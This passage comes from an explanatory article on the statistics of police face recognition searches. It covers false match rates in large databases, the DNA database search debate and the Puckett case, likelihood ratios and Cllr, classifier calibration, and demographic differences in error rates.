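A larger database also makes the wrong faces more convincing. The top-ranked face in a non-mated search is the most similar stranger in the database, and the closest of 19 million strangers will usually resemble the person more than the closest of 180,000. In the Cognitec test, the top wrong face scored above 0.70 in only a third of non-mated searches. On the national database, the formula predicts it would usually score above 0.80.

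Raising the threshold to suit the size of the database offsets the extra false matches but causes more missed ones. A police force that searches without a threshold cannot make this adjustment. As the database grows, its candidate lists stay the same length, but the faces on them look more like the person sought. This makes the task harder for the human reviewer and for an eyewitness who later sees the candidate in a photo lineup, an effect that researchers have tested in experiments.

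Most of these lookalikes share the person's sex, ethnicity and approximate age. NIST therefore extends the formula to demographic groups. If the database holds n₁ people from group 1, n₂ from group 2 and so on, the rate for a searched person from group i is approximately:

FPIRᵢ ≈ FMRᵢ₁ × n₁ + FMRᵢ₂ × n₂ + …

The false match rate for two people depends on their groups, so the chance of a false match in a search depends on who is enrolled. Suppose a database holds 900,000 people from group A and 100,000 from group B. Suppose also that strangers from the same group falsely match once in 10 million comparisons, and strangers from different groups once in a billion. A search for someone from group A then returns a false match about 9% of the time, and a search for someone from group B about 1%. Enrolling another 100,000 people from group B would nearly double the rate for group B searches, while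 enrolling 100,000 more from group A would leave it almost unchanged.

When police arrest members of one group more often and keep their photographs, the other members of that group face a higher risk of a false match, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone. If police also search for members of that group more often, the two effects multiply, so a group with twice the enrolled photographs and twice the searches gets about four times the false matches.

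NIST considers fingerprints and irises largely free of this problem, because their false match rates hardly depend on demographic group. For faces, it warns against completely ignoring false matches between groups, since young people of different sexes, for instance, are falsely matched with each other fairly often.

### The argument over DNA databases

Forensic scientists have argued since the 1990s about a closely related question in DNA searches. A DNA profile records which variants a person carries at a set of places on the genome, called markers. The match probability p is the chance that a random unrelated person has the same profile. If police already suspect a man and his profile matches the crime sample, the match is 1/p times as probable if he left the sample as if someone else did, and this figure is called the likelihood ratio. The dispute is about how, if at all, the ratio changes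 when police have no suspect, search N profiles and find exactly one match.

In 1996 the US National Research Council recommended multiplying the match probability, p, by the size of the database, N. The National Academies' *Statistical Issues* explains why by comparing a search to tossing coins. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is about one in a million, so that result would be good evidence of a trick. But if someone repeats the 20 tosses often enough, all heads is bound to turn up, and it is no longer evidence of a trick. Searching a database is like repeating the tosses. If the person who left the sample is not in the database, the chance of at least one match is no more than N × p. This is the same quantity as N × FMR in a face search.

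Anders Stockmarr supported a correction of the same size in 1999 for a different reason. As Storvik and Egeland summarise his argument in *The DNA database search controversy revisited* (2006), nobody had this man in mind before the search, so the hypothesis "he is the source" comes from the same data used to test it. Stockmarr preferred the hypothesis that the source is in the database, which investigators could state before searching. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) sets out the derivation. If the source is in the database, there is exactly one match as long as none of the other N − 1 people match by chance, which has probability (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. If the source is elsewhere, exactly one of the N people has to match by chance, which has probability N × p × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 1/(N × p), so the evidence appears N times weaker than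 in a case without a search.

Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, had already argued the opposite. The court is trying one man, and the DNA evidence is that his profile matches and the other N − 1 profiles in the database do not. His match has a likelihood ratio of 1/p, as it would without a search. The other profiles' failure to match rules those people out as possible sources, which makes the evidence against him slightly stronger than if police had tested him alone.

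Balding and Donnelly's best argument concerns a hypothetical database of everyone on Earth. If a search of it finds a single match, and the laboratory has made no mistake, that person must be the source. Multiplying the match probability by N, the size of the database, would make this conclusive evidence worthless. The National Research Council recognised the difficulty, saying that a search of the whole population should give a definitive answer, but its rule cannot produce one. Balding and Donnelly also point out that a defence lawyer could exploit the rule. If police had found a suspect by ordinary means and matched his DNA, the lawyer could demand a database search and then claim that finding no other match had weakened the case.

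They accept that suspects found by a search may well be innocent more often than other suspects, because there may be no other evidence against such a suspect, or there may be evidence in his favour, such as an alibi. This weakens the case as a whole, although the DNA evidence is as strong as before.

Much of the disagreement disappears once both sides calculate the posterior probability, the probability that the man is the source after all the evidence. Meester and Sjerps made this case in *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* (2003), arguing that likelihood ratios alone cause the conflict. A likelihood ratio has to be multiplied by the prior odds, the odds before the DNA evidence, and each side's ratio belongs with different prior odds. "This man is the source" starts with very low odds, which the match raises a great deal, while "The source is in the database" starts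 with much higher odds, which the match raises much less.

### The Puckett case

According to Washington Monthly's *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010), police in 2003 reopened the case of Diana Sylvester, a nurse murdered in San Francisco in 1972. They recovered a degraded DNA sample with only five and a half of the usual 13 markers, searched a database of 338,000 convicted sex offenders and violent criminals, and found one match, John Puckett. The match probability was one in 1.1 million.

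Suppose that two million men could have committed the murder and that, before the DNA evidence, each was equally likely to have done so. Call this number M. The search rules out everyone in the database except Puckett, which leaves M − N other men, each with a chance p of having the same profile. The posterior probability is:

P(source) = 1 / (1 + (M − N) × p)

The 1,662,000 men outside the database would include, on average, about 1.51 who match by chance. The probability that Puckett is the source is then 1/2.51, or 39.8%. If police had tested only him instead of searching the database, the probability would have been 35.5%. The search makes the case against him slightly stronger, as Balding and Donnelly argued, but on these assumptions he is still probably innocent.

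Both likelihood ratios give the same result when combined with the right prior odds:

| Hypothesis | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puckett is the source | 1 to about 2 million | about 1.32 million | 0.66 |
| The source is in the database | 0.203 | 3.25 | 0.66 |

Odds of 0.66 correspond to a probability of 39.8%. Combining the likelihood ratio from one row with the prior odds from the other would give a result that is wrong by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

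The calculation in the lower row also gives the positive predictive value. The base rate is the chance that the source is in the database, 338,000 out of two million, or 17%. TPIR is 100%, because this simplified model assumes that the true source's DNA always matches, and FPIR is about N × p, or 31%. With these values, the formula again gives about 40%. The National Research Council's N × p therefore corresponds to a false positive identification rate, while a court needs to know how often a match is correct. Storvik and Egeland reach the same conclusion using conventional error rates. They show that if errors are counted only among searches that produced exactly one match, and so led to a trial, the error rate equals the posterior probability of innocence.

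Washington Monthly called the 31% the "actual chance of a false match". It is the expected number of chance matches if the source is not in the database, whereas the probability that Puckett was innocent was 60% on the assumptions above. The judge excluded the 31% figure as essentially irrelevant and barred the defence from telling the jury that police had found Puckett through a database search. When jurors asked how he had become a suspect, they got no answer. *DNA matches aren't always a lock* (Felch and Dolan, 2008) covered the trial in the Los Angeles Times soon after it ended.

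The jury did hear "one in 1.1 million", which is easily mistaken for the chance of innocence. The prosecutor also told the jury, as evidence of guilt, that California had about nine million men in 1972, so only eight or nine of them would have this profile. Taken by itself, this means that a man with the profile had roughly a one in nine chance of being the source. With M at nine million, the formula gives 11% after the search.

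Other assumptions favour the prosecution. A list of convicted sex offenders and violent criminals is more likely to include a murderer than a random list of men. If each man on it was five times as likely to be the killer as a man outside it, the 39.8% rises to 77%. Three women also testified that Puckett had attacked them in the 1970s. But none of the 26 fingerprints from the flat were his, and the judge did not let the jury hear about an earlier suspect who had a bloodstained parking ticket in his van. The jury convicted Puckett in 2008.

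The match probability was uncertain because the laboratory had relied on unclear readings for two markers. Slooten and Meester show in *Forensic identification* (2012) that using the average value of an uncertain match probability overstates the case against a suspect. The correct value is the average plus the variance divided by the average. If the standard deviation is as large as the average, the effective match probability doubles, and Puckett's 35.5% without a search falls to about 22%.

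These assumptions affect the answer far more than the search does, and Balding and Donnelly's position on the search itself is the stronger one. *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* (2012) calls it the prevalent and best-supported view, while noting that some professional bodies still recommended otherwise. Meester and Slooten's review, *DNA database matches* (2020), treats the two likelihood ratios as mathematically equivalent and considers each the more natural choice in some searches. The expected number of other people who would match is more useful to a jury or an investigator than either ratio.

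### What carries over to faces

An investigator with a face match needs the same posterior probability, and can get it only by estimating how likely the person sought was to be in the database. A bigger database is more likely to contain that person, but it also contains more strangers who might match. In the DNA model with equal prior odds, these two effects nearly cancel. In practice they may not, because the people a police force adds can be much less likely to be offenders than those already enrolled.

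Suppose a force has photographs of 25,000 local offenders, and 40% of its searches are for someone among them. With a TPIR of 95% and an FMR of one in a million, 1,000 searches return 380 right faces and about 25 wrong ones. The force then adds 825,000 driving licence photographs, which raises the share of mated searches to 50%. If TPIR stays the same, 1,000 searches now return 475 right faces and about 850 wrong ones, so the correct share of returned faces falls from 94% to 36%. Unless the force raises the threshold, it gets 95 more true leads but over 800 more false ones.

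DNA analysts have a great advantage in estimating p. They know from population samples how common each variant is, and they can use a genetic model to calculate from these frequencies how rare a whole profile is. The National Research Council found that estimates from different subgroups of the same racial group usually agreed to within a factor of about ten.

Even this model has been controversial. A search of Arizona's database of 65,000 profiles found 122 pairs of people who shared at least nine markers, which critics took as proof that the official rarity figures were wrong. Weir's *The rarity of DNA profiles* (2007) replies that 65,000 profiles form more than two billion pairs, so we should expect some matches, just as in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. Family relationships and shared ancestry further increase the number of matches.

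Face scores have no such model, so nobody can work out from the features of a face how many other people would score above 0.80 against it. An FMR is an average over the people and pictures in a test, and the rate for a particular face may be many times higher. Researchers can estimate likelihood ratios from face scores, but only by using collections of comparison photographs.

Excluding everyone else also helps less with faces than with DNA. A clear DNA mismatch rules a person out, apart from laboratory error, but the right person can get a low face score. At a threshold of 0.90, Cognitec's software missed the right person in 8% of mated searches. Balding and Donnelly note that false exclusions reduce the benefit, though some remains as long as the right person is more likely to match than a stranger.

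DNA and face matches also differ in how they can be checked. After a DNA search, a laboratory with enough material can test further markers, which provide new information about the suspect. The National Research Council's 1992 report recommended that courts hear only about these additional markers. After a face search, however, an officer who compares the two photographs is largely looking at the same resemblance that put the candidate at the top of the list, so the officer's agreement does little to rule out a lookalike.

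### Whether the person is in the database at all

Recognising non-mated searches, in which the person is not in the database, would be more useful than a better estimate of the average error rate. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology try to do this in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* by looking at where the candidate's other photographs rank in the search results.

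The researchers reason that a stranger often comes top because of something particular to one picture, such as an expression, a beard or the lighting, so the stranger's other photographs should rank much lower. If the candidate is the person in the probe image, the other photographs should also rank near the top. A candidate whose other three pictures rank 2nd, 3rd and 5th is probably the right person, but ranks of 60th, 400th and 2,000th probably indicate a stranger. The researchers trained a small neural network to make this decision from the three ranks.

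To test it, they took people with at least five photographs each in MORPH, a research collection that includes many mugshots. They used each person's newest photograph as the probe and put four others in the database. They searched for each person twice, once with those four present and once with them removed, and kept a fifth of the results for the final test. The table compares methods on photographs of Black men, using a modern face matcher called AdaFace. The last row is for CAFace, which combines several photographs of a person before scoring them.

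| Method | Original photographs | Blurred | Low resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of other photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% | 93.3% |
| Threshold on the highest score | 71.4% | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| CAFace | 87.1% | 92.8% | 93.5% |

These are the shares of searches that each method correctly classified as mated or non-mated. The 26-point gap between the ranks and the threshold is impressive but probably overstates the new method's advantage. The researchers set the threshold for a false positive rate of one in 10,000 rather than for the best overall accuracy, so a different threshold would probably have done better. The comparison also does not separate missed matches from false ones. CAFace's slight lead at low resolution suggests that much of the improvement comes from having several photographs of each person, however a system uses them.

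The method depends on a good matcher. With FaceNet, an older network, accuracy on low-resolution photographs fell to between 50% and 54%, little better than chance. The researchers also trained a separate model for each demographic group and each kind of simulated image damage, so a police force would have to know which model suits a real frame from a security camera.

Half of the test searches were mated, so 97.7% is not the chance that an accepted candidate is the right person. If the method makes both kinds of error equally often, about 83% of accepted candidates would be correct when one search in ten is mated, and about 30% when one in a hundred is.

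The databases in the test were also small. Each contained only people from the same demographic group as the probe, a sensible precaution because most lookalikes come from that group, but even the largest had only about 18,000 photographs. In a database of 19 million, many more strangers could rank above the right person's other photographs, and the top-ranked stranger is more likely to resemble the right person in every picture. A brother or twin may do so in a database of any size. A police force would need to test the method on its own database, with relatives included, before relying on it to clear or accuse anyone.

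## Converting a score into a measure of evidence

Forensic statisticians do not ask whether a score clears a threshold. They ask how many times more often such a score occurs when two photographs show the same person than when they show different people. The answer is a likelihood ratio, as in the DNA cases. For a score s it is:

LR(s) = f(s | same person) / f(s | different people)

Here f is a probability density, which describes how often scores close to s occur. Suppose 2% of same-person pairs and 0.002% of different-person pairs score between 0.84 and 0.85. A score in that range then has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the photographs show the same person, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 does neither.

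According to the *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*, examiners who compare faces are moving from verdicts such as "it is a match" to likelihood ratios, which the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) strongly recommends.

### Three meanings of "99%"

As with DNA, an investigator has to multiply the likelihood ratio by the prior odds to get the odds that a suspect is the person in the picture. Suppose a camera has filmed a thief in a city, and the prior odds that a particular resident is the thief are 1 to 100,000. A face score with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 is strong evidence, but it raises the odds only to 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%, so the resident is still almost certainly innocent. If other evidence had already narrowed the field so that the prior odds were 1 to 10, the same score would give odds of 100 to 1, a probability of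 about 99%.

A provider's "99%" could refer to a score, an error rate or a probability of identity, and these have very different consequences for the resident:

| Possible meaning of "99%" | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the resident is the thief |
|---|---|---|
| A similarity of 99 on the provider's scale | unknown without test data | unknown |
| A 1% error rate: one different-person pair in 100 scores above the threshold | at most 100 for a match | at most about 0.1% |
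| A 99% chance of identity | 9.9 million, given these prior odds | 99% |

The limit of 100 in the middle row is the highest possible share of same-person pairs scoring above the threshold, 100%, divided by the share of different-person pairs that do, 1%. An officer who takes a 1% error rate to mean a 99% chance that this resident is a true match overstates the odds of a true match by a factor of about 100,000.

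### How to build the conversion

An analyst first has to choose the relevant population, which is the group the offender would belong to if the suspect is innocent. *Score based procedures for the calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (Morrison and Enzinger, 2018) derives this population from the defence's hypothesis. If a witness saw a young man, the alternatives are other young men, who will tend to score higher against a young male suspect than people in general do. Comparing him with the general population will therefore make the likelihood ratio too high.

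The next step is to collect pairs of photographs that resemble those in the case. If the case involves a blurred frame from a shop camera and a custody portrait, each pair should combine a similar frame with a similar portrait. *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* (Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues, 2024) found that pairs with the same attributes as the test images, such as pose and expression, gave better ratios than random pairs. *Calibration of score based likelihood ratio estimation* found that matching pairs on image quality or facial features gave better results than a naive choice of pairs.

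The number of pairs limits how large a likelihood ratio the analyst can justify. In a well-calibrated system, the chance that a different-person pair gets a ratio of k or more is at most 1/k, because wherever the ratio is at least k, the different-person density is at most 1/k of the same-person density, which cannot add up to more than one. An analyst therefore needs at least 1,000 different-person pairs to expect to see even one with a ratio of 1,000 or more.

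*From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems* (Vergeer, 2026) derives from this a rule of thumb that ratios from 1/100 to 1,000 require about 100 same-source scores and 1,000 different-source scores. For faces, two photographs each of 100 people would supply the same-person scores. Comparing those 200 photographs with pictures of 20 other people would give 4,000 different-person scores, although these would not be independent. A force could build this collection with modest effort and reuse it in every case for which it is representative. Large databases are a concern, however, because under the same limit a search of 19 million images could find up to 19,000 strangers with a ratio of 1,000 or more.

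The analyst then fits a model to the two sets of scores. One option is to draw a smooth curve through each set and divide one height by the other. Another is logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

ln(odds of same person in the training pairs) = a × s + b

These odds partly reflect how many pairs of each kind the analyst happened to collect, so the analyst subtracts that part:

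ln LR(s) = a × s + b − ln(same-person pairs / different-person pairs)

With 100 same-person and 1,000 different-person pairs, the last term adds 2.3. If a is 40 and b is −32.3, scores of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 have likelihood ratios of about 7, 55 and 400. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026), which applies this method to disputed texts, warns that without good calibration a likelihood ratio no longer represents the weight of evidence.

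Finally, the analyst has to test the conversion on new pairs of photographs, showing people who do not appear in the training data. When Morrison and Enzinger tested their method on voices, they removed every recording of the speakers under test from the training scores. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) adds that the test data should match the conditions of the case as closely as possible, which is often as hard as it is for the training data.

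### The cliff at a threshold

In the logistic example, scores of 0.799 and 0.801 have likelihood ratios of 7.1 and 7.7. They are practically the same evidence, but a threshold of 0.80 discards the first and makes the second a match. It also treats 0.801 the same as 0.95, which is far stronger evidence.

The Cognitec results described earlier show how much information the threshold discards. At 0.80, TPIR was 99.0% and FPIR 2.7%, so a match of unspecified strength has a likelihood ratio of 99.0/2.7, or 37, in favour of the search being mated. Subtracting neighbouring rows of the laboratory's figures gives the ratio for each range of scores:

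| Highest score in the search | Mated searches | Non-mated searches | Likelihood ratio | Correct if one search in ten is mated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.6 | 7% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 5.5% | 0.2% | about 28 | about 75% |
| above 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | at least 120 to 1,150 | at least 93% to 99% |

The second row matters most to a police force. A highest score between 0.80 and 0.85 was more common when the person was *not* in the database, so a candidate who just clears the threshold is weak evidence that the search has found anyone. If one search in ten is mated, 80% of matches above 0.80 are correct, but only 7% of those between 0.80 and 0.85 are. An officer who sees only the word "match" cannot tell whether it has a 7% or a 99% chance of being correct. The bottom row uses the two upper bounds on FPIR worked out earlier,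 and rounding makes the row above it imprecise.

In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology recommended that forensic examiners first declare a match or non-match at a preset threshold and then report the error rates. Morrison and Enzinger tested this approach in a simulation where they knew the true likelihood ratios. At every threshold they chose, the approach produced ratios much further from the true values than any other method they tried.

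A police force still has to decide whether to act, so it needs a cut-off somewhere. With a calibrated likelihood ratio, as *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) points out, the cut-off follows directly from the costs of the errors and the prior odds. Acting is worthwhile when:

LR > (cost of a false match / cost of a missed match) × prior odds against

If a wrongful stop is ten times as bad as a missed suspect and the prior odds of a true match are 1 to 1,000, the likelihood ratio must exceed 10,000 to justify a stop. At even prior odds, it need only exceed 10.

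### Measuring whether the ratios are right

The usual measure of a likelihood ratio system is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. It takes pairs for which testers know the truth and charges each pair according to how misleading its ratio was:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person pairs]

A same-person pair receives a penalty of only 0.014 if the system gives it a likelihood ratio of 100, but 6.7 if the system gives it a ratio of 1/100. A different-person pair receives a penalty of 1.6 for a ratio of 2 and 6.7 for a ratio of 100, so the measure penalizes strong support for a false match much more than weak support.

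A perfect system has a Cllr of 0. A system that always gives a ratio of 1, and so provides no evidence either way, has a Cllr of 1. If Cllr is above 1, users would do better on average to ignore the system. Testers can also split Cllr into discrimination error and calibration error. After the test, they adjust the ratios to the best possible calibration without changing their order, then recalculate Cllr. The new value measures the system's failure to tell people apart. The difference between the old and new values is calibration error, which a better method of converting scores into ratios could remove.

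There is no agreed value for a good Cllr. In *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (2024), Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated systems, 80 of which reported Cllr. For face comparison, the best results on each set of images ranged from 0.12 to 1.662, and the reviewers could not tell whether good results came from good methods or easy images. They recommend that researchers test on shared public datasets.

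Cllr also gives equal weight to ratios that wrongly implicate someone and ratios that wrongly clear someone. A buyer whose main worry is the arrest of innocent people should ask for the two averages separately, and for the largest ratio that any different-person pair received.

### Results for faces

Macarulla Rodriguez and colleagues tested three face recognition networks on an ENFSI proficiency test from 2015. It consists of 17 comparisons between police portraits and surveillance video, and 18 human participants had already taken it. The researchers tried several ways of choosing and combining video frames, with these results:

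| Method | Cllr |
|---|---|
| ArcFace, best case | close to 1 |
| FaceNet | 0.8 |
| Human participants | 0.46 |
| QMagFace, with frames weighted by quality | 0.26 |
| QMagFace, with frames that share the most attributes with the portraits | 0.13 |

On this test, a police force using ArcFace would have gained almost nothing from the scores, while QMagFace outperformed the human participants. But the test had only 17 comparisons. If about half show the same person, a single same-person pair with a likelihood ratio of 1/1,000 would add about 0.6 to Cllr. The researchers also tried many combinations on the same 17, so the best figure probably overstates performance.

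In the same study, sharpening blurred faces with the CodeFormer software raised the images' measured quality but made the likelihood ratios worse, perhaps because the software adds details that the camera never recorded. A police force that enhances pictures before searching should test the effect first.

Human examiners also have a calibration problem. They usually report their conclusions in words, such as "strong support", which some scales equate with a likelihood ratio between 1,000 and 10,000. In *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026) estimated the likelihood ratios that examiners' answers support. They reanalysed a study in which 57 facial examiners each judged the same 20 pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale. They modelled the answers for each pair as a bell curve, combined the curves separately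 for same-person and different-person pairs, and compared the results.

The highest ratio for any pair was about 27, although 30 of the 57 examiners had chosen "strong support" for that pair. All eight different-person pairs got ratios below 1, as they should, but so did one of the 12 same-person pairs. The 20 ratios give a Cllr of about 0.36, which is respectable but optimistic, because the model was built from the same answers. The researchers conclude that examiners' language overstates the evidence by several orders of magnitude.

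That conclusion may be too strong for easier photographs. The original study used pairs chosen partly for their difficulty, and its eight different-person pairs are too few to support likelihood ratios in the thousands, even if examiners are accurate enough to warrant them. Still, nobody who uses the verbal scale for photographs like those in the study has data to justify it. With prior odds of 1 to 100,000, a likelihood ratio of 27 leaves the chance that two photographs show the same person below 0.03%.

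### Similar faces and typical faces

A face score measures how alike two faces are, but the strength of a resemblance as evidence also depends on how many other people share it. Neumann and Ausdemore (2019), in *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, explain this with blood types. If blood at a crime scene has the same type as the suspect's, the match is much stronger evidence when the type is AB negative, which under 1% of people have, than when it is O positive, which about 40% have. The likelihood ratio is over 100 for AB negative and 2.5 for O positive. A method that records only whether the types agree gives both matches the same ratio.

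Morrison and Enzinger's simulation shows the same problem with a continuous measurement. They gave each person an average value for some feature, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 across the population. Repeated measurements of one person varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1. If the measurement from the crime scene exactly equals the suspect's average, the true likelihood ratio is 2.2 when that value is 0 (the most common in the population), 3.3 when it is 2, and 11 when it is 4. A similarity score alone cannot distinguish these cases, because the similarity is perfect in all three.

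Scores that measure only the similarity between voices can lose much of the useful information in real recordings. Morrison and Enzinger compared a telephone call with police interviews under the conditions of an actual case, using recordings of 61 speakers. Similarity-only scores had a Cllr of 1.018, no better than having no evidence. Scores that also accounted for how typical each voice was, using recordings of another 105 speakers, had a Cllr of 0.415. Morrison and Enzinger conclude that analysts should not use similarity-only scores, and that converting them to likelihood ratios later cannot restore the missing information about typicality.

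Neumann and Ausdemore reject score-based likelihood ratios altogether as measures of evidence. In their simulations, the ratios tended to be too high, including for innocent suspects. Some methods try to solve this by building the score distributions around the particular suspect, but these can give contradictory results. If only A or B could have left a trace, the ratio built around A can support B while the ratio built around B supports A. This cannot happen with a true likelihood ratio, because swapping the two hypotheses inverts the ratio.

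Vergeer replies that there is no single true likelihood ratio, since the value always depends on the data, the model and what counts as the evidence. If the evidence is the score, the ratio for the score is a correct answer to a narrower question. Vergeer shows mathematically that, averaged over many cases, nearly every kind of well-calibrated system improves on the prior odds alone. Methods that model the original features do better on average but often need far more data. They too can be biased against particular suspects, because of the choice of features or a model that fits poorly.

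Vergeer's argument is a good reason not to discard face scores, but it depends on calibration. Vergeer accepts that even the best kind of system can leave a court worse off than no system at all if it is badly calibrated. A system that is right on average can also be wrong for particular groups of people. A similarity-only score gives ratios that are too low for people with unusual faces and too high for people with common-looking faces, so it can overstate the evidence against an innocent person who looks ordinary.

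Vergeer notes that nobody knows how far, if at all, neural network scores already reflect rarity. *Improving the evidential value of low quality face images with aggregation* reports that proposed score-based methods for faces have ignored typicality, and addresses this with a statistical model that takes the population into account. A police force can make a rougher check with its existing software by comparing the probe image with photographs of several thousand other people of similar age, sex and ethnicity. If dozens of them score as high as the suspect, the suspect's score is weak evidence, whatever value the average conversion gives.

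### Calibrating a classifier's probabilities

Machine learning researchers usually calibrate probabilities rather than likelihood ratios. Their basic tool is the reliability diagram, which groups a system's predictions by stated probability and plots the share of each group that turned out to be true. The points lie on the diagonal for a calibrated system, and those at high probabilities fall below it for an overconfident one.

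Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram as one number. It is the average gap between the stated and actual shares, weighted by the number of predictions in each group:

ECE = Σ (predictions in group / all predictions) × |actual share − average stated probability|

Suppose a system makes 1,000 predictions. For 600 of them, it gives an average probability of 98%, but only 90% are correct. For the other 400, the average is 70%, and 68% are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 percentage points.

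The modern work on this problem began with Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who found that deep networks were often much more confident than accurate. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw output z by a constant T, chosen on labelled data, before converting it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

When z is 4.6, the stated probability is 99% if T is 1 and 91% if T is 2. Like the calibration described earlier, changing T keeps the predictions in the same order.

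A low ECE is weak reassurance in high-stakes uses. If half the test pairs show the same person, a system that outputs 50% every time has an ECE of zero, but its Cllr is 1, the value for a system that provides no information. Errors among rare high scores also barely raise ECE. If one prediction in 1,000 is above 99% and all of those predictions are wrong, they add only 0.1 percentage points to the ECE.

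Temperature scaling also can't correct for a change in the base rate. If half the calibration pairs were matches, a stated confidence of 99% corresponds to only a 9% chance of a match where one pair in 1,000 is a match. Platt scaling, which is logistic regression applied to the score, includes a constant that can correct for this change, but only if someone knows the new base rate.

Recent work increasingly combines the two traditions. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) converts the outputs of fake-speech detectors into likelihood ratios, so that the detector supplies the evidence and the user decides what to do with it. One of its methods applies Platt scaling and then fits a flexible curve to each set of scores, but this can give a higher score a lower ratio. Assuming bell curves of a particular form makes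 the conversion a straight line, which avoids the problem.

A system can be well calibrated on average but not at the extremes. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) trained neural networks to produce likelihood ratios directly from measured features. Its median run reached a Cllr of 0.0225, about 30% of which was calibration error. In the worst of its 21 runs, mid-range ratios were well calibrated, but the very small and very large ratios, which would matter most in a criminal case, were not.

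All these methods require labelled data, meaning predictions whose correct answers someone has established independently. Without labels, nobody can tell whether predictions given 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. The data also have to come from the setting where the system will be used, because a different camera, population or base rate can make the calibration inaccurate. *Biometric score calibration for forensic face recognition* found that likelihood ratios from speaker, face and fingerprint systems varied significantly with the choice of training data.

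A force can get labels from volunteers or from a random sample of past matches. By the rule of three, checking a claim of 99% accuracy takes about 300 independent matches at that level, all of them correct.

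## Checking whether a threshold holds for other faces and poorer images

The error rates used to choose a threshold are measured on particular people and photographs. A police force that searches for other people, or with other photographs, may get different error rates at the same threshold. Researchers call this difference between test data and the data used in practice a distribution shift.

### Three kinds of shift

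The inputs change if a police force tests its software on portraits and then searches with stills from a shop camera. The base rate changes if the force starts searching in more cases where the offender has no custody photograph. The population of lookalikes changes if the database gains more people who resemble the person sought, or if the force searches for people from a group whose faces the software distinguishes poorly.

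| What changes | Effect at a fixed threshold | Effect on calibrated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (poorer images) | TPIR usually falls; FPIR may rise, fall or stay the same | Wrong, in a direction that depends on the score |
| Base rate (fewer mated searches) | TPIR and FPIR stay the same, but fewer matches are correct | Too high |
| Lookalikes (more of them, or closer ones) | FPIR rises; TPIR hardly changes | Too high |

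A likelihood ratio remains valid when only the base rate changes, because the user supplies the prior odds. It can be wrong when the faces differ from those used to calculate it or the images are poorer.

Even a small rise in wrong scores can matter a great deal. Suppose the highest wrong score in each non-mated search follows a normal curve, the familiar bell shape. A threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average lets through 0.1% of these searches. If wrong scores rise by half a standard deviation, the same threshold is only 2.59 above the new average and lets through about 0.5%. Stricter thresholds are even more sensitive in relative terms:

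| Rise in wrong scores | Threshold set for 0.1% | Threshold set for 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Half a standard deviation | 0.5% | 0.008% |
| One standard deviation | 1.8% | 0.055% |

A rise of one standard deviation multiplies the error rate by 18 in the middle column and by 55 in the last.

Calibrated probabilities also become inaccurate. Suppose correct scores follow a curve of the same width as wrong scores, 99% of them exceed the 0.1% threshold, and half of all searches are mated. A score at the threshold then has an 89% chance of being correct. If wrong scores rise by one standard deviation, the true chance drops to 37%, but the software still reports 89%. Poor images can cause the opposite error. If correct scores fall by one standard deviation and wrong scores don't change, many more correct matches score near the threshold, so a score there has a 98% chance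 of being correct and the reported 89% is too low.

In *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023), Norman, Agarwal and Farid measured the effect of lookalikes. They placed a photograph of the right person among five other faces and checked whether the software ranked that person first. FaceNet succeeded 94.9% of the time when the other faces were not especially similar, and 75.5% of the time when they were the five most similar faces in a collection of 8,000 computer-generated people.

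Relatives are the extreme case. Workshop slides by NIST's Grother attribute very high scores between photos labeled as different people to twins and siblings, and to database errors that file one person under two identities. About 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins. A test on mostly unrelated volunteers is a poor guide to how often a search will return a suspect's brother.

### The Cognitec results by ethnicity, sex and age

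At a threshold of 0.80, Cognitec's software had an average FPIR of 2.7%. The National Physical Laboratory broke this down into 0.04% for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Dividing the groups by sex reveals a sharper pattern:

| Volunteers | Number | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.85 | TPIR at 0.85 | TPIR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 92.1% |
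| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 1.2% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 83.0% |

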